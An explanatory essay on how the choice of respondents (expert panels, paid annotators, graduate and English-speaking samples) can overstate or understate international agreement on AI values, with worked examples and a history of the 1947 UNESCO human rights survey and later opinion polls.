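# Who Is Asked: Expert Panels, Annotator Pools and the Measurement of Global Agreement on AI Values

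## How a sample can misstate agreement between countries

Researchers, governments and AI companies have tried to find out what people want from artificial intelligence by running surveys, convening experts to draft ethical principles, paying people to rate AI answers and inviting public comment. Researchers call these procedures elicitation. When people in many countries give similar answers, such as that AI should be fair or truthful, whether this shows global agreement depends on whom the organisers asked. The people they reach tend to have more schooling and better internet access than the world's population as a whole.

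Samples of educated, connected people sometimes exaggerate agreement between countries, since such people may resemble one another everywhere. But a narrow sample can also make two countries look further apart than they are, as simple arithmetic shows.

### How human judgments reach an AI system

Developers first train a large language model to continue text, using a very large body of writing, and then train it further to behave as an assistant. Most deliberate human judgment enters at the second stage. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, describe the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators, usually paid by companies, compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjust the assistant to produce answers that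 the reward model scores highly.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) found that the annotator pools in the alignment papers it reviewed were usually small, with fewer than 100 people, though one had 13,000. Developers normally train a single reward model, which averages out disagreement among annotators. *Label from Somewhere* (2026) warns of "false universals", averages that reflect the norms of the most numerous or most vocal annotators. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises a more basic doubt. It argues that annotators' answers often express no genuine preference, a problem that better sampling would not fix.

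Developers can also write principles down. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, an AI system judges answers against a short list of principles drawn partly from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that the public has generally had no say in the list.

The remaining route is public consultation, as in OpenAI's CoVal, a dataset of public input on how models should behave. However, the people who then work with such data may not be drawn from the public. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) took requests from CoVal on which annotators disagree and had five graduate students in computer science write the ideal answers. This is a sensible way to try out a new annotation tool, but readers should not treat the answers as a finding about what people want.

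### From a population to a sample

The target population is the set of people whom a result should describe, such as all adults in twenty countries or all users of a chatbot. The sampling frame is the list or channel from which researchers can draw participants, and people outside it cannot take part. If the frame is a website that hires people for online tasks, a farmer without internet access has no chance of selection. Self-selection occurs when people choose whether to participate, and that choice may be related to their views. Someone alarmed by AI, or fond of it, has more reason than most to spend twenty minutes answering questions about it. A larger sample corrects neither problem, because drawing thirteen thousand people from a narrow frame only describes that frame more precisely.

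A nationally representative sample matches a country's population on stated characteristics but may not match it on others. For example, a sample can match the census on age, sex and region and still have twice the population's share of graduates. The term "nationally representative" therefore tells readers little unless they know which characteristics the researchers matched.

The best-known label for narrow samples is WEIRD, which Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) introduced in *The Weirdest People in the World?* for people from Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic societies. They cited a count of participants in leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007, in which 68% came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialized countries, which hold about 12% of the world's population. In the main journal of social psychology, 67% of the American samples consisted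 solely of undergraduates on psychology courses. They estimated that an American undergraduate was over 4,000 times more likely to become a research participant than a person from outside the West.

A narrow sample is more misleading when its members are far from the middle of the human range. Henrich and colleagues compared populations in visual perception, fairness, cooperation, moral reasoning and other domains. They found that WEIRD participants were frequently at one end, with Americans further out than other Westerners and university-educated Americans often further out still. They cautioned that most psychological phenomena lacked proper comparative data, and they expected many similarities to emerge. They also left personal values out of the review because researchers already expect values to vary. The WEIRD paper is therefore not direct evidence about surveys of AI values, though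 people sometimes cite it as if it were. Henrich and colleagues wanted journal reviewers to ask "Which people?" of every general claim, and that question applies to these surveys too.

A WEIRD sample is not a fault in itself. *It is OK to be a WEIRD science*, a post on the psychology blog Replication Index, objects to researchers apologising for a narrow sample and then generalising anyway. It recommends that they name the population they sampled and make claims only about that population. For example, a survey of American chatbot users can be used to describe that group.

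Four filters can separate a worldwide target population from the people who end up answering:

- **Countries.** Researchers choose where to recruit, and a country they leave out contributes nothing to the result.
- **People within a country.** The frame may reach students, city dwellers or office workers far more easily than anyone else.
- **Language.** A questionnaire in English excludes everyone who cannot read it comfortably.
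- **Volunteering.** Of the people who could take part, only some choose to.

A sample can cover many countries and still be narrow in other ways. The PRISM survey, whose answers Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed, reached 75 countries, a large number for this field, but its 1,500 participants were all English-speaking crowdworkers.

The language of a questionnaire can change people's answers as well as exclude those who cannot read it. Harzing (2005), in *Does the Use of English-language Questionnaires in Cross-national Research Obscure National Differences?*, tested this on 3,419 students of business and similar subjects in 24 countries. Half the students in each country received a questionnaire in English, and half received the same one in their native language. They could not choose the language, which prevented self-selection. The questions covered cultural values, the ideal job and reasons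 for picking courses. On 64 of the 68 questions, the countries differed less in English than in their own languages, and on 58 the reduction was statistically significant. Harzing attributes this to respondents adjusting their answers, perhaps without noticing, to the culture associated with the language. All these students could read English, so the effect is in addition to any caused by excluding people who cannot. A student sample cannot show how large the effect is among older or less educated respondents.

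### A wrong average and a wrong gap

Suppose researchers ask people in two countries whether they support a rule that an AI system must always disclose that it is a machine. The between-country gap is the difference between the two countries in the share who say yes. A skewed sample can misstate the average level of support or the gap, but only an error in the gap is an error about agreement. Even a correct average does not show whether the countries agree, because two countries at 54% each have the same average as two countries at 74% and 34%. Replication Index criticizes pooled results in psychology on similar grounds, since a precise average over very different populations may describe none of them.

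The figures below are invented. In both examples the researchers interview only graduates.

| | Graduates' share of population | Support among graduates | Support among others | Support in whole population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Example 1:** country A | 40% | 80% | 70% | 74% |
| **Example 1:** country B | 10% | 70% | 30% | 34% |
| **Example 1:** gap | | **10 points** | | **40 points** |
| **Example 2:** country A | 40% | 90% | 60% | 72% |
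| **Example 2:** country B | any | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| **Example 2:** gap | | **40 points** | | **22 points** |

In Example 1, the true figure for A is 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 70 = 74, and for B it is 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 30 = 34, so the countries are 40 points apart. The researchers find 80% and 70%, a gap of 10 points, and could easily report a broad international consensus. They would also miss the division inside B, where graduates and everyone else differ by 40 points.

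In Example 2, the sample overstates the gap between the countries instead. Graduates in A are unusually supportive of the rule, while education makes no difference in B. The true figures are 72 in A and 50 in B, a gap of 22 points, but the researchers find a gap of 40.

The error in the gap depends on how far graduates are from the national figure in each country. In Example 1, they are 6 points above it in A and 36 points above it in B, so interviewing only graduates raises B's figure more than A's and narrows the gap by 30 points. In Example 2, they are 18 points above it in A and level with it in B, so the gap widens by 18 points. If graduates were 10 points above the national figure in both countries, the average would be wrong by 10 points but the gap would be right. The average can also be right while the gap is wrong, if graduates in A and B differ from their national figures by the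 same amount in opposite directions. Weighting, which counts some answers more than others so that the sample matches the population, cannot correct the error in either example because the sample contains no non-graduates.

Some researchers prefer narrow samples for comparing countries. *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, a study of questionnaire scales developed by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, notes his case for homogeneous samples. Education, gender and age can all affect measured values, he argues, so comparing similar people keeps those effects from being mistaken for cultural differences. On this view, the 10 points in Example 1 correctly measure how far graduates in A differ from graduates in B. The mistake is to report them as the difference between the two populations, which is what a claim of worldwide agreement is about.

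*Do Student Samples Provide an Accurate Estimate of the General Public?* (Hanel and Vione, 2016) compared students with everyone else on seven attitudes in 59 countries and on five personality traits in 25 of them. Students' national medians did not cluster more tightly than the general public's, which they would have done if students were alike the world over. On attitudes to personal and sexual matters such as abortion and homosexuality, the spread among students was slightly wider, with a standard deviation of 1.74 against 1.56 on a ten-point scale, but the difference was not statistically significant.

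Yet in some countries students differed from the public, and the direction varied. They rated themselves as less conscientious than the public in Brazil, China and Germany, and as more conscientious in Colombia and Pakistan. A researcher who compared only German and Colombian students would therefore misjudge the difference in conscientiousness between the two countries, even though student samples across all the countries gave about the right amount of variation. Hanel and Vione tried to predict the size of the differences between students and the public from how strongly a country's culture stresses individual autonomy, and mostly failed.

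Some of this irregularity is probably noise, since the average country supplied only about 106 students. The students were also about twenty years younger than the people they were compared with, so the study cannot separate the effect of education from that of age. It is still evidence against any general rule that students, or educated people generally, understate differences between countries. Researchers have to measure whether a sample understates or overstates those differences for the particular question and countries they are studying.

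### Agreement on a word and agreement on a case

The arithmetic so far assumes that everyone answers the same question. Suppose that 90% of people in each of two countries agree that AI should be fair, and that both samples represent their populations perfectly. A university then uses an AI system to rank applicants. Most people in one country think it fair to apply the same cut-off to everybody, while most in the other think it fair to give credit to applicants from poor schools. The countries show no gap on whether AI should be fair but a large gap on what is fair in this case, and no change in how survey respondents are recruited would remove that discrepancy.

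There is some evidence that this happens with AI. Participants in *Lost in Translation* (2026) took fairness to require access and inclusion, and one said that "you can't call it fair if people cannot even access it". The study uses the term "translation gaps" for differences between the intended meaning of a universal principle and how people in a given place interpret it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale mention a similar result from the Global AI Dialogues, a cross-country study. Participants broadly agreed that AI in education should be accessible, but Nigerian participants took this to be about the quality of the output, while Japanese and German participants took it to be about personalisation.

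Psychologists have studied this more systematically for values in general. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier work showing that people in Turkey value equality as much as people elsewhere in Europe but endorse gender equality less strongly. In their first study, Hanel and colleagues asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to describe situations in which a given value matters. For "protecting the environment", 62% of the Brazilians mentioned putting rubbish in a bin, against 3% of the Indians. Differences that large were rare, and people's examples varied so much within each country that few national patterns emerged.

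A second study, with 677 students in Brazil and Britain, reversed the task by asking participants to read an example and choose the value it served. They mostly chose the intended value, for 94 of 138 examples in Brazil and 110 of 137 in Britain, including many examples from the other country. A few examples divided the two groups sharply. For "Living your own life and not following the crowd", 83% of the British participants chose freedom, while 84% of the Brazilians chose self-discipline. People in different countries can therefore use the same word for a value and disagree widely about which cases it covers, but these results don't justify assuming that they usually do. The second study left out India because the Indian students had answered in English and the researchers often struggled to interpret their replies. The researchers suspected that the students' English was good enough for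 rating scales but not for open questions, so the language filter affected even this study of meaning.

Disagreement over a case can also make people's values look more different than they are. In *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, a reply to the WEIRD paper, Baumard and Sperber (2010) discussed economic games, in which players typically decide how to share money and results vary widely between societies. They suggested that players in different places may interpret the situation differently, without any deep psychological difference between them. Two people with the same idea of fairness will divide a sum differently if one thinks of it as a gift and the other as wages. Likewise, two people who disagree about whether a chatbot should give medical advice may hold the same values but picture different alternatives, because one lives near a clinic and the other lives a day's travel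 from the nearest doctor.

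## The World Values Survey: whether education makes values more Western

To test whether educated respondents make countries look more alike than they are, researchers need a survey that asks graduates and everyone else the same questions. The World Values Survey is the largest survey that does this. According to *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (2022), a nonprofit organisation with an international network of researchers has run it since 1981 in rounds called waves. It publishes the answers to each question. The questions cover 13 categories, including trust, security, religion, ethical norms, economic values, and science and technology.

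The survey began as a narrower project, as *Cultures as networks of cultural traits* (2020) recounts. Its founders wanted to know whether economic conditions were changing attitudes in industrialised countries, and the first wave covered 24 countries. By the sixth wave (2010–2014), the survey covered 60 countries. Interviewers questioned at least 1,000 adults in each, face to face or by phone, in samples meant to represent the national adult population. Face-to-face interviews can reach people whom an online panel would miss.

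Jackson and Medvedev (2024) warn in *Worldwide divergence of values* that the World Values Survey may neglect some groups, such as indigenous populations. *A New Way to Look at the Data* adds that respondents are mostly literate and willing to complete a questionnaire. If the survey under-represents the least educated, it probably understates how much graduates differ from the rest of their country.

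### Measuring the distance between two populations

The main study of education in these data uses a measure called the cultural fixation index, which Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, adapted from population genetics. Geneticists use the original index to find how much of the variation in a gene lies between populations rather than within them. The cultural version replaces genes with survey questions and gene variants with answers. For a yes/no question it is:

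index = (variance of the groups' shares) ÷ p(1 − p)

Here p is the average share answering yes. The index is 0 when the groups have identical shares and 1 when everyone in one group answers yes and everyone in the other answers no.

In the two invented countries, 74% and 34% of the population support a rule that AI must disclose that it is AI, compared with 80% and 70% of graduates.

| | Shares answering yes | p | Variance | p(1 − p) | Index |
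|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole populations | 74% and 34% | 0.54 | 0.20² = 0.04 | 0.248 | 0.16 |
| Graduates only | 80% and 70% | 0.75 | 0.05² = 0.0025 | 0.1875 | 0.013 |

Interviewing only graduates reduces the gap by three-quarters, from 40 points to 10, but it reduces the index by more than nine-tenths, because the index squares differences. Muthukrishna and colleagues caution that a score of 0.6 is not twice the distance of 0.3. (Their accepted manuscript prints a variance that divides by the number of groups minus one. With two groups this would double both results and allow a score of 2, so the table divides by the number of groups, which fits their stated maximum of 1.)

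The index can also be calculated from how often people disagree. If the two whole populations are pooled in equal numbers, two people drawn at random give different answers 49.7% of the time. Two people from the same country do so 41.7% of the time on average. The index is the difference of 8 points divided by 49.7, which is 16%. About a sixth of the disagreement in the pool is therefore due to the difference between the countries, and the rest is within each country.

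For a full questionnaire, researchers calculate the index for each question and take the mean. The index uses the whole distribution of answers, whereas older measures compare national averages. Brazil and Turkey, for example, score 38 and 37 on Hofstede's individualism scale, even though Brazilians vary more in their beliefs and values than Turks do. But the mean does not show which questions separate two populations, or in which direction.

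### Graduates and the distance to the West

White and Muthukrishna (2026), in *Higher education predicts global cultural similarity to WEIRD countries*, applied the index to 268,992 people surveyed in 95 countries between 2005 and 2022. They grouped people within each country by education and measured each group's distance from other countries. More educated people were significantly closer to WEIRD countries, such as the English-speaking industrialised countries and those of Western Europe. LSE, Muthukrishna's university, announced in *Higher education linked to Western cultural values worldwide* (2026) that in 70% of the countries, more educated people were significantly closer to the United States than their less educated compatriots were. Russians with a degree, for instance, were much closer to Americans than Russians with little education, who were very distant.

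Education had no significant association with closeness to China, Russia or India. If schooling simply made people more cosmopolitan, or moved their answers towards a world average, graduates should have been closer to those countries as well. Income and self-reported social status did not show the same pattern as education, which counts against the idea that Western values come with prosperity. Muthukrishna's explanation is that school systems around the world still reflect their Western origins. The data cannot confirm this, because people who already hold Western values may stay in education longer.

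The 70% is a share of countries, not a measure of how far graduates have moved. With an average of about 2,800 respondents per country, even a modest difference can be statistically significant. To know how badly a graduate sample misleads, a researcher needs the size of the shift on each question.

Muthukrishna warns that researchers who compare students in Nairobi or São Paulo with students in New York or London may be "dramatically underestimating" how different the cultures are. Closeness to the West matters most in comparisons like these, but the inference needs another step because the study measured distance to Western countries rather than to Western students. Henrich and colleagues found that university-educated Americans are often even more unusual by global standards than other Americans. If education changes people's values in both Nairobi and New York, it may narrow the gap between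 the two student bodies less than it narrows the gap between Nairobi's students and the American public.

The result is even weaker evidence of how students in Nairobi and São Paulo compare with each other. Two groups can both become more similar to the United States while becoming less similar to each other. In another invented example, countries A and B start out with identical publics.

| | Yes to question 1 | Yes to question 2 | Index, distance to the United States |
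|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Public in A and in B | 50% | 50% | 0.099 |
| Graduates in A | 75% | 50% | 0.051 |
| Graduates in B | 50% | 75% | 0.051 |

On the index, graduates in both countries are about half as far from the United States as their compatriots are. But the distance between A and B is 0 for the general populations and 0.067 for graduates, and the two groups of graduates are further from each other than from Americans. A survey of graduates would find a cultural difference between A and B that does not exist in the general populations.

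In LSE's announcement, White warns against concluding that education makes people everywhere the same. She stresses that highly educated groups around the world remain very diverse, and that this diversity has shifted in a Western direction. Only a comparison of graduates in different countries can show whether it has also shrunk. The closest thing to such a comparison is Hanel and Vione's small study, in which students differed between countries about as much as the general public did.

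### Education and liberal values in rich and poor countries

An earlier analysis of much the same data suggests that gaps are wider among educated people. In *Can education change the world?*, Van Hiel, Van Assche and colleagues (2018) combined two waves of the World Values Survey with a wave of its European counterpart, covering 139,991 people in 96 countries. They scored each person on a single scale of what they call liberalization values. People score high if they put freedom, self-expression and quality of life ahead of authority, religion, family values and economic and physical security. The researchers asked whether the link between education and this score depends on a country's place in the Human Development Index, which combines income, health and education.

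Education makes values more Western, and the effect is strong. In the table, β is how many standard deviations the score rises when education rises by one standard deviation.

| Country's level of human development | β for education |
|---|---|
| Two standard deviations below average | 0.03 (not significant) |
| One below | 0.12 |
| One above | 0.30 |
| Two above | 0.39 |

People in highly developed countries also have higher scores, so education raises scores most where they are already high. Van Hiel and colleagues conclude that education amplifies the differences between developed and developing countries. Based on their coefficients, people with average education score about 0.88 standard deviations higher in a country one standard deviation above average in development than in a country one standard deviation below. Among people whose education is one standard deviation above average,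 the difference is about 1.06 standard deviations, a fifth more.

That calculation compares equally educated people, but a researcher with a graduate sample wants to know about whole populations. How far graduates are from their national average in values depends both on β and on how much more education they have than their country's average. Suppose graduates everywhere have 1.5 standard deviations more education than the world average, while the general population is 0.5 above that average in the richer country and 0.5 below it in the poorer one. Graduates then score 1.0 × 0.30 = 0.30 above the national average in the richer country and 2.0 × 0.12 = 0.24 above it in the poorer one, so a graduate sample would widen the gap between the countries by only 0.06. If the poorer country's population were 1.0 below the world average, its graduates would score 2.5 × 0.12 = 0.30 above their national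 average, and a graduate sample would not widen the gap at all.

The education levels in this example are invented, but in real samples too, graduates in poor countries are a small and unusual group, which partly offsets the weaker effect of education there. When graduate samples are compared with whole populations, the amplification seems likely to persist only in the least developed countries, where β is close to zero.

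Van Hiel and colleagues explain the pattern by arguing that education liberalises students more when the surrounding climate is liberal. A 1930s study of Bennington College in Vermont, for example, found that students from mostly conservative families became more liberal each year. In Muthukrishna's account, by contrast, schools spread Western values wherever they are. The near-zero β in the poorest countries fits the first explanation better, though it does not show that schools there reinforce conservative values, which would require a negative β. Measurement may also contribute to the pattern. If the items on the scale correlate less with one another in poor countries, the extra noise would pull β towards zero even if education had the same effect everywhere. The design is also correlational, as Van Hiel and colleagues acknowledge, so liberal values may lead governments to provide more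 education, as well as the reverse.

### How both results can hold

Both studies can be right, partly because they measure different things. White and Muthukrishna averaged over many beliefs, values and behaviours, while Van Hiel and colleagues used one scale. For example, graduates in a poor country could be closer to Americans in how much they trust strangers but no closer on divorce or religion. They would then score as more Western overall on the index, but their scores on the liberalization scale would show no change.

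The results are compatible even on a single question, if graduates move towards the United States by different amounts in different countries. Suppose 80% of people support a statement in the United States, 60% in country A and 50% in country B. If graduates in both countries are halfway between their compatriots and the Americans, their support is 70% in A and 65% in B, and the gap between the two countries falls from 10 points to 5. If graduates in A are four-fifths of the way to the American figure and graduates in B only a tenth, their support is 76% and 53%, and the gap rises to 23 points. In both examples, graduates are closer to the Americans than their compatriots are. Muthukrishna's warning fits the first example, and Van Hiel and colleagues' slopes resemble the second.

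A sample of graduates therefore probably makes the world's values look more Western than they are. But the finding about education and the West does not show whether such a sample overstates or understates agreement between two non-Western countries.

### Values have moved apart since 1981

If schooling simply pulled everyone towards the same values, countries should also converge as schooling spreads. Jackson and Medvedev tested for convergence in the 76 countries that had taken part in more than one wave, with 406,185 respondents. They put the answers to 40 questions on a scale from 0 to 1, calculated each country's mean for each question, and measured how widely those means were spread in each wave. The spread grew on 27 questions. Averaged over all 40, it rose by 28%, according to *Is modernization widening cultural differences?*, a later review.

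Countries diverged most on tolerance and obedience. The spread among countries rose by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42% on whether children should learn obedience. In the first surveys of Australia and Pakistan, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the most recent surveys, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did. The distance between the two countries on this question, measured by the cultural fixation index, rose from about 0.005 to 0.11.

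New countries joined the survey over the years, which could have made values appear to diverge. Jackson and Medvedev therefore repeated the analysis on 33 countries with data from the 1990s, the 2000s and the 2010s. Values in these countries were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but the distance between them did not change significantly afterwards. Divergence has slowed, and neighbouring countries have become more alike. White and Muthukrishna's data begin in 2005, so they mostly cover the period of slower divergence.

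Countries can diverge even if more educated people within each country hold more Western values. Much of the divergence occurred because rich Western countries changed quickly while average answers in Asia and Africa stayed fairly stable on the most divisive questions. Pakistani graduates could be closer to Australians than other Pakistanis are, while the gap between those graduates and Australians is still wider than it was in the 1990s. The divergence is evidence against the expectation that expanding education will by itself bring countries into agreement, and it means that a finding of agreement between countries can go out of date.

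### The dispute over Many Labs 2

Psychologists have argued over the same sampling problem in their own experiments. Many Labs 2 (2018) repeated 28 studies with 15,305 participants at 125 sites in 36 countries. Only 3 of the 28 effects differed significantly between more and less WEIRD countries. Many readers took this as evidence that culture matters little for psychological findings.

Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, reply that the samples contained too little cultural variation for a fair test. The samples came from universities and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, whereas more than 700 million adults worldwide have never been to school. Of the participants, 39% came from the United States. On the cultural fixation index, the average participant's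 country was only 0.062 from the United States. Germany is at 0.069, and the most distant countries are at about 0.3.

They also simulated the project to find how often its method would detect real cultural differences. They began with an effect of typical size in the United States and shrank it in proportion to a country's cultural distance, down to zero in the most distant countries. The comparison of more and less WEIRD countries detected this difference in 28% of simulations, and in only 4% when the effect shrank by just half in the most distant countries. So a null result from this design is weak evidence that culture makes no difference.

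It does not follow that culture makes a difference, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues do not claim to have shown that it does. When they reanalysed the real data with the cultural fixation index in place of the two-way classification, the conclusions of Many Labs 2 hardly changed. They attribute this to the same shortage of variation, which no reanalysis can fix. The critics also have a stake in the argument, as they include the three people who wrote the original WEIRD paper, and White and Muthukrishna.

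The distance of 0.062 describes countries more than students. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues gave each participant the score of a whole country, so the figure shows that the project recruited mostly in countries similar to the United States. Their further claim that students and online workers are more Western than their compatriots depends on evidence like White and Muthukrishna's. Country labels can also mislead because many participants at some sites were born abroad, up to 61% in the United Arab Emirates. Adding a site in another country therefore did not always add people from that country.

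### A test for questions about AI

None of these results comes from questions about how AI should behave, and because they vary by topic, applying them to AI is risky. Researchers could settle the matter by putting the same AI questions to samples that represent each country's adults by education, including those with little or no schooling. For each question, they would calculate the gap between every pair of countries twice, once among graduates and once in the whole population, to see whether graduate samples overstate or understate agreement.

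White, Muthukrishna and Norenzayan (2021), in *Cultural similarity among coreligionists within and between countries*, found that members of the same world religion share cultural traits even when they live in different countries. The same kind of analysis could test whether graduates in different countries also share cultural traits.

Researchers would have to avoid at least two errors in such a study. The first is mistaking the effects of age for those of education, so they would have to compare people of similar age. The second comes from small samples. In a country where a tenth of adults are graduates, a national sample of 1,000 contains only about 100 of them. If exactly half the people in each of two countries favoured a rule, chance alone would produce an average index of about 0.005 between two samples of 100 graduates, compared with 0.0005 between two full samples of 1,000. This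 noise would make graduates look more divided than they are. It is more than a third of 0.013, the index for shares of 80% and 70%. Researchers would therefore have to interview extra graduates, or compare them with equally small random samples of the whole population.

They should also report each question separately, with the direction of the gap. An average over twenty AI questions could show no effect of education if graduates in different countries agreed with each other more than non-graduates did about disclosure, but less about whether a chatbot may discuss religion.

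## Human rights declarations: who was consulted and who supports them

Governments and developers who want one standard for AI across many countries often turn to human rights. Anthropic took some of the principles for Constitutional AI from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and UNESCO built its 2021 Recommendation on AI ethics around human rights. The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration in December 1948, and its 30 articles cover matters from torture to schooling. Part of its appeal is the belief that people everywhere already accept it. If they do, a developer can use it without surveying anyone. The evidence for that belief comes from a few dozen intellectuals, the diplomats of the late 1940s and, much later, respondents to opinion polls, and these groups answered quite different questions.

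### The UNESCO survey of 1947

Eleanor Roosevelt chaired the UN Commission on Human Rights, whose eighteen members were to draft an international bill of rights. UNESCO, then a new organisation, wanted to supply the philosophy behind it. The anthropologist Mark Goodale describes this effort in the UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* issue (2018). UNESCO's first director-general, Julian Huxley, and a young French philosopher on his staff, Jacques Havet, decided to survey thinkers around the world. In March and April 1947 they sent between 150 and 170 questionnaires to individuals, social institutions and state organisations. Each questionnaire came with a short history of national rights declarations and a list of specific rights to consider. They received about sixty replies, a response rate of 35% to 40%.

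Gandhi, the composer Arnold Schoenberg and the Italian philosopher Benedetto Croce replied. Havet wrote in 1948 that the answers reflected "nearly all the world's national groups and nearly all ideological approaches". Goodale, drawing on archival research, describes the replies as far less comprehensive than such accounts suggest. Of the eleven replies the Courier reprinted in 2018, nine came from Europeans and Americans, one from S. V. Puntambekar of India and one from Lo Chung-Shu of China. None came from Africa or Latin America, and a British writer, Leonard Barnes, wrote the essay on the rights of colonised peoples. The Courier's editors chose these eleven, so the proportions in the full set may differ, but an editor choosing for variety would probably not have left out many African replies.

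A committee of eight met in Paris in June 1947 to evaluate the answers. Apart from Lo, its members were British, French, Belgian and American. Lo and the British political theorist Harold Laski had written some of the answers themselves. The committee sent its conclusions to Roosevelt's Commission. Most of the Commission's members had not known that UNESCO was running a survey, and some were angry. In December the Commission voted 8 to 4, with one abstention, against distributing the report to UN member states or using it in the drafting.

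UNESCO published a book from the survey in 1949, and for decades it was almost the only source on the survey. It contains thirty replies, plus an essay on the Soviet conception of rights that UNESCO had paid a legal scholar to write. Goodale reports in the *Introduction for Letters to the Contrary*, his 2018 edition of the survey papers, that he found 22 more replies in the archives, as well as some refusals that gave reasons. Morris Ernst, a co-founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, declined because he thought the era of "passing general resolutions in regard to liberty" was over. Some people who replied also rejected the premise. The British art historian Herbert Read, for example, wrote that rights and freedoms did not seem to him to exist on a universal scale.

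Refusals like Ernst's are a case of self-selection, so a reader who looks only at the replies will overestimate agreement. The questionnaire's list of rights may also make respondents appear closer in their views than if they had answered without one.

Later scholars still treated the survey as proof that the principles behind human rights are present in every culture. Historians rediscovered it in the late 1990s, when Asian politicians and postcolonial critics were attacking human rights as a Western export. In 2005 a political theorist told Goodale that UNESCO had shown these principles to be universal. The theorist was relying on a 2001 book by Mary Ann Glendon, which relied mainly on UNESCO's own 1949 book. Goodale considers that reading implausible, and in *The Myth of Universality* (2018) he examines why it was so attractive. He still thinks the survey arguably captured a wider range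 of views than the Commission did. On that account, it is more useful as a record of how thinkers disagreed in 1947 than as evidence that they agreed.

### The anthropologists' objection and the delegates' part

Melville Herskovits, an American anthropologist, also replied to UNESCO, and his answer became better known than the survey. Goodale found a 1947 letter in which Herskovits offered the American Anthropological Association a revised version to forward to the Commission. The association published it in its journal that December under the name of its executive board. The association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* (2020) summarises his argument that "universal" rights encoded European and American ideas about the individual and private property, and would end up serving imperial aims.

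The association now describes the text as Herskovits's personal work, which only later came to represent something like its official position. Readers had mistaken his reply for the view of the whole profession, a similar error to treating sixty replies as the view of the world. The association did put a declaration to its members in 1999, and a majority voted for it. That declaration commits anthropologists to defending human rights. The 2020 statement combines the two positions, affirming that rights are inherent in human existence and that earlier attempts to write them down were culture-bound.

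In openDemocracy's *How human rights went global*, Susan Waltz, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, answers the charge of Western authorship by tracing who changed what in the 1948 declaration. The first outline drew heavily on a draft by a Chilean lawyer and on constitutions from around the world. Delegates from India, the Dominican Republic and Denmark had "all men" replaced with "all human beings". Egypt's delegate supplied wording that extended the rights to people in colonies. The Philippine delegate opposed a proposal to make allowances for cultural practices in the article on torture, arguing that culture could not excuse it. Saudi Arabia wanted to let people marry at "legal marriageable age", but the Pakistani delegate won with "full age", which she thought would more clearly rule out child marriage.

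This is good evidence that Western governments did not write the Declaration alone, and the argument over marriage shows that the disputes were not simply between the West and everyone else. It is much weaker evidence about the views of the world's population. Most of Africa and much of Asia were still under colonial rule and had no delegates of their own. The delegates who attended were highly educated. Charles Malik of Lebanon and Pengjun Zhang of China, who were officers of the Commission with Roosevelt, had doctorates from Harvard and Columbia. White and Muthukrishna's results suggest that such people tend to hold values closer to Western ones than their compatriots do, although Zhang argued in the Commission for a Confucian approach.

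The General Assembly adopted the Declaration with no votes against and eight abstentions, from the Soviet bloc, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. A few delegates called the text an expression of world public opinion (De Baets, 2026), although nobody had polled the public.

### What the public thinks of human rights

Pollsters have since asked people in 24 nations whether the UN should actively promote human rights in its member states (WorldPublicOpinion, 2024). On average, 70% were in favour and 19% against, and supporters outnumbered opponents in every nation. Support reached 94% in Kenya, 91% in Germany and Argentina, 87% in Nigeria and 85% in Mexico. Governments' records vary by region in a different way, so they are a poor guide to what citizens tell pollsters. *International Differences in Support for Human Rights* reports that support, judged by treaty ratification and the strength of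 regional human rights systems, is strongest in Europe and the Americas, weaker in Africa, and weaker still in the Arab countries and Southeast Asia.

The results are less encouraging when the question is worded differently. Human Rights Watch (2018) describes a survey in which 36% of respondents believed that only criminals and terrorists benefit from human rights. The share was 61% in Brazil, 50% in Argentina and 47% in Mexico. The polls differ in date and method, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, many Argentines and Mexicans seem to want the UN to promote human rights while also suspecting that criminals get most of the benefit.

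The Human Rights Perception Polls cover in more detail what people know about rights and whom they trust. In *Taking Root*, a book based largely on these polls, Ron, Golden and colleagues argue that most people in India, Mexico, Morocco and Nigeria broadly support human rights but often have no connection to local rights groups. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Data-driven optimism for global rights activists*, the team surveyed 2,400 adults across Mexico, 1,100 in and around Rabat and Casablanca, and 1,680 in and around Mumbai in 2012, then 1,000 in and around Lagos in 2014. Outside Mexico, they interviewed extra rural residents and members of minorities, then weighted the results to correct for this. A poll in Colombia covered adults across the country. Interviews were usually face to face, according to OpenGlobalRights.

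The table uses figures from OpenGlobalRights' *The struggle for a truly grassroots human rights movement*, in which only the Latin American samples are national. The Indian sample covers Mumbai and the surrounding countryside, which are probably not typical of India. The team also chose countries with active rights movements and enough political freedom for pollsters to ask about human rights. They regarded Mexico, Colombia, Morocco and India as best cases for the spread of human rights ideas, so familiarity elsewhere may well be lower than in the table.

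| Group | Often hear the term "human rights" | Have met a human rights worker |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico, elites | 90% | 86% |
| Mexico, general public | about 40% | 11% |
| Colombia, general public | 49% | 18% |
| Rabat, Casablanca and surroundings | 54% | 7% |
| Mumbai and surroundings | 20% | 1% |

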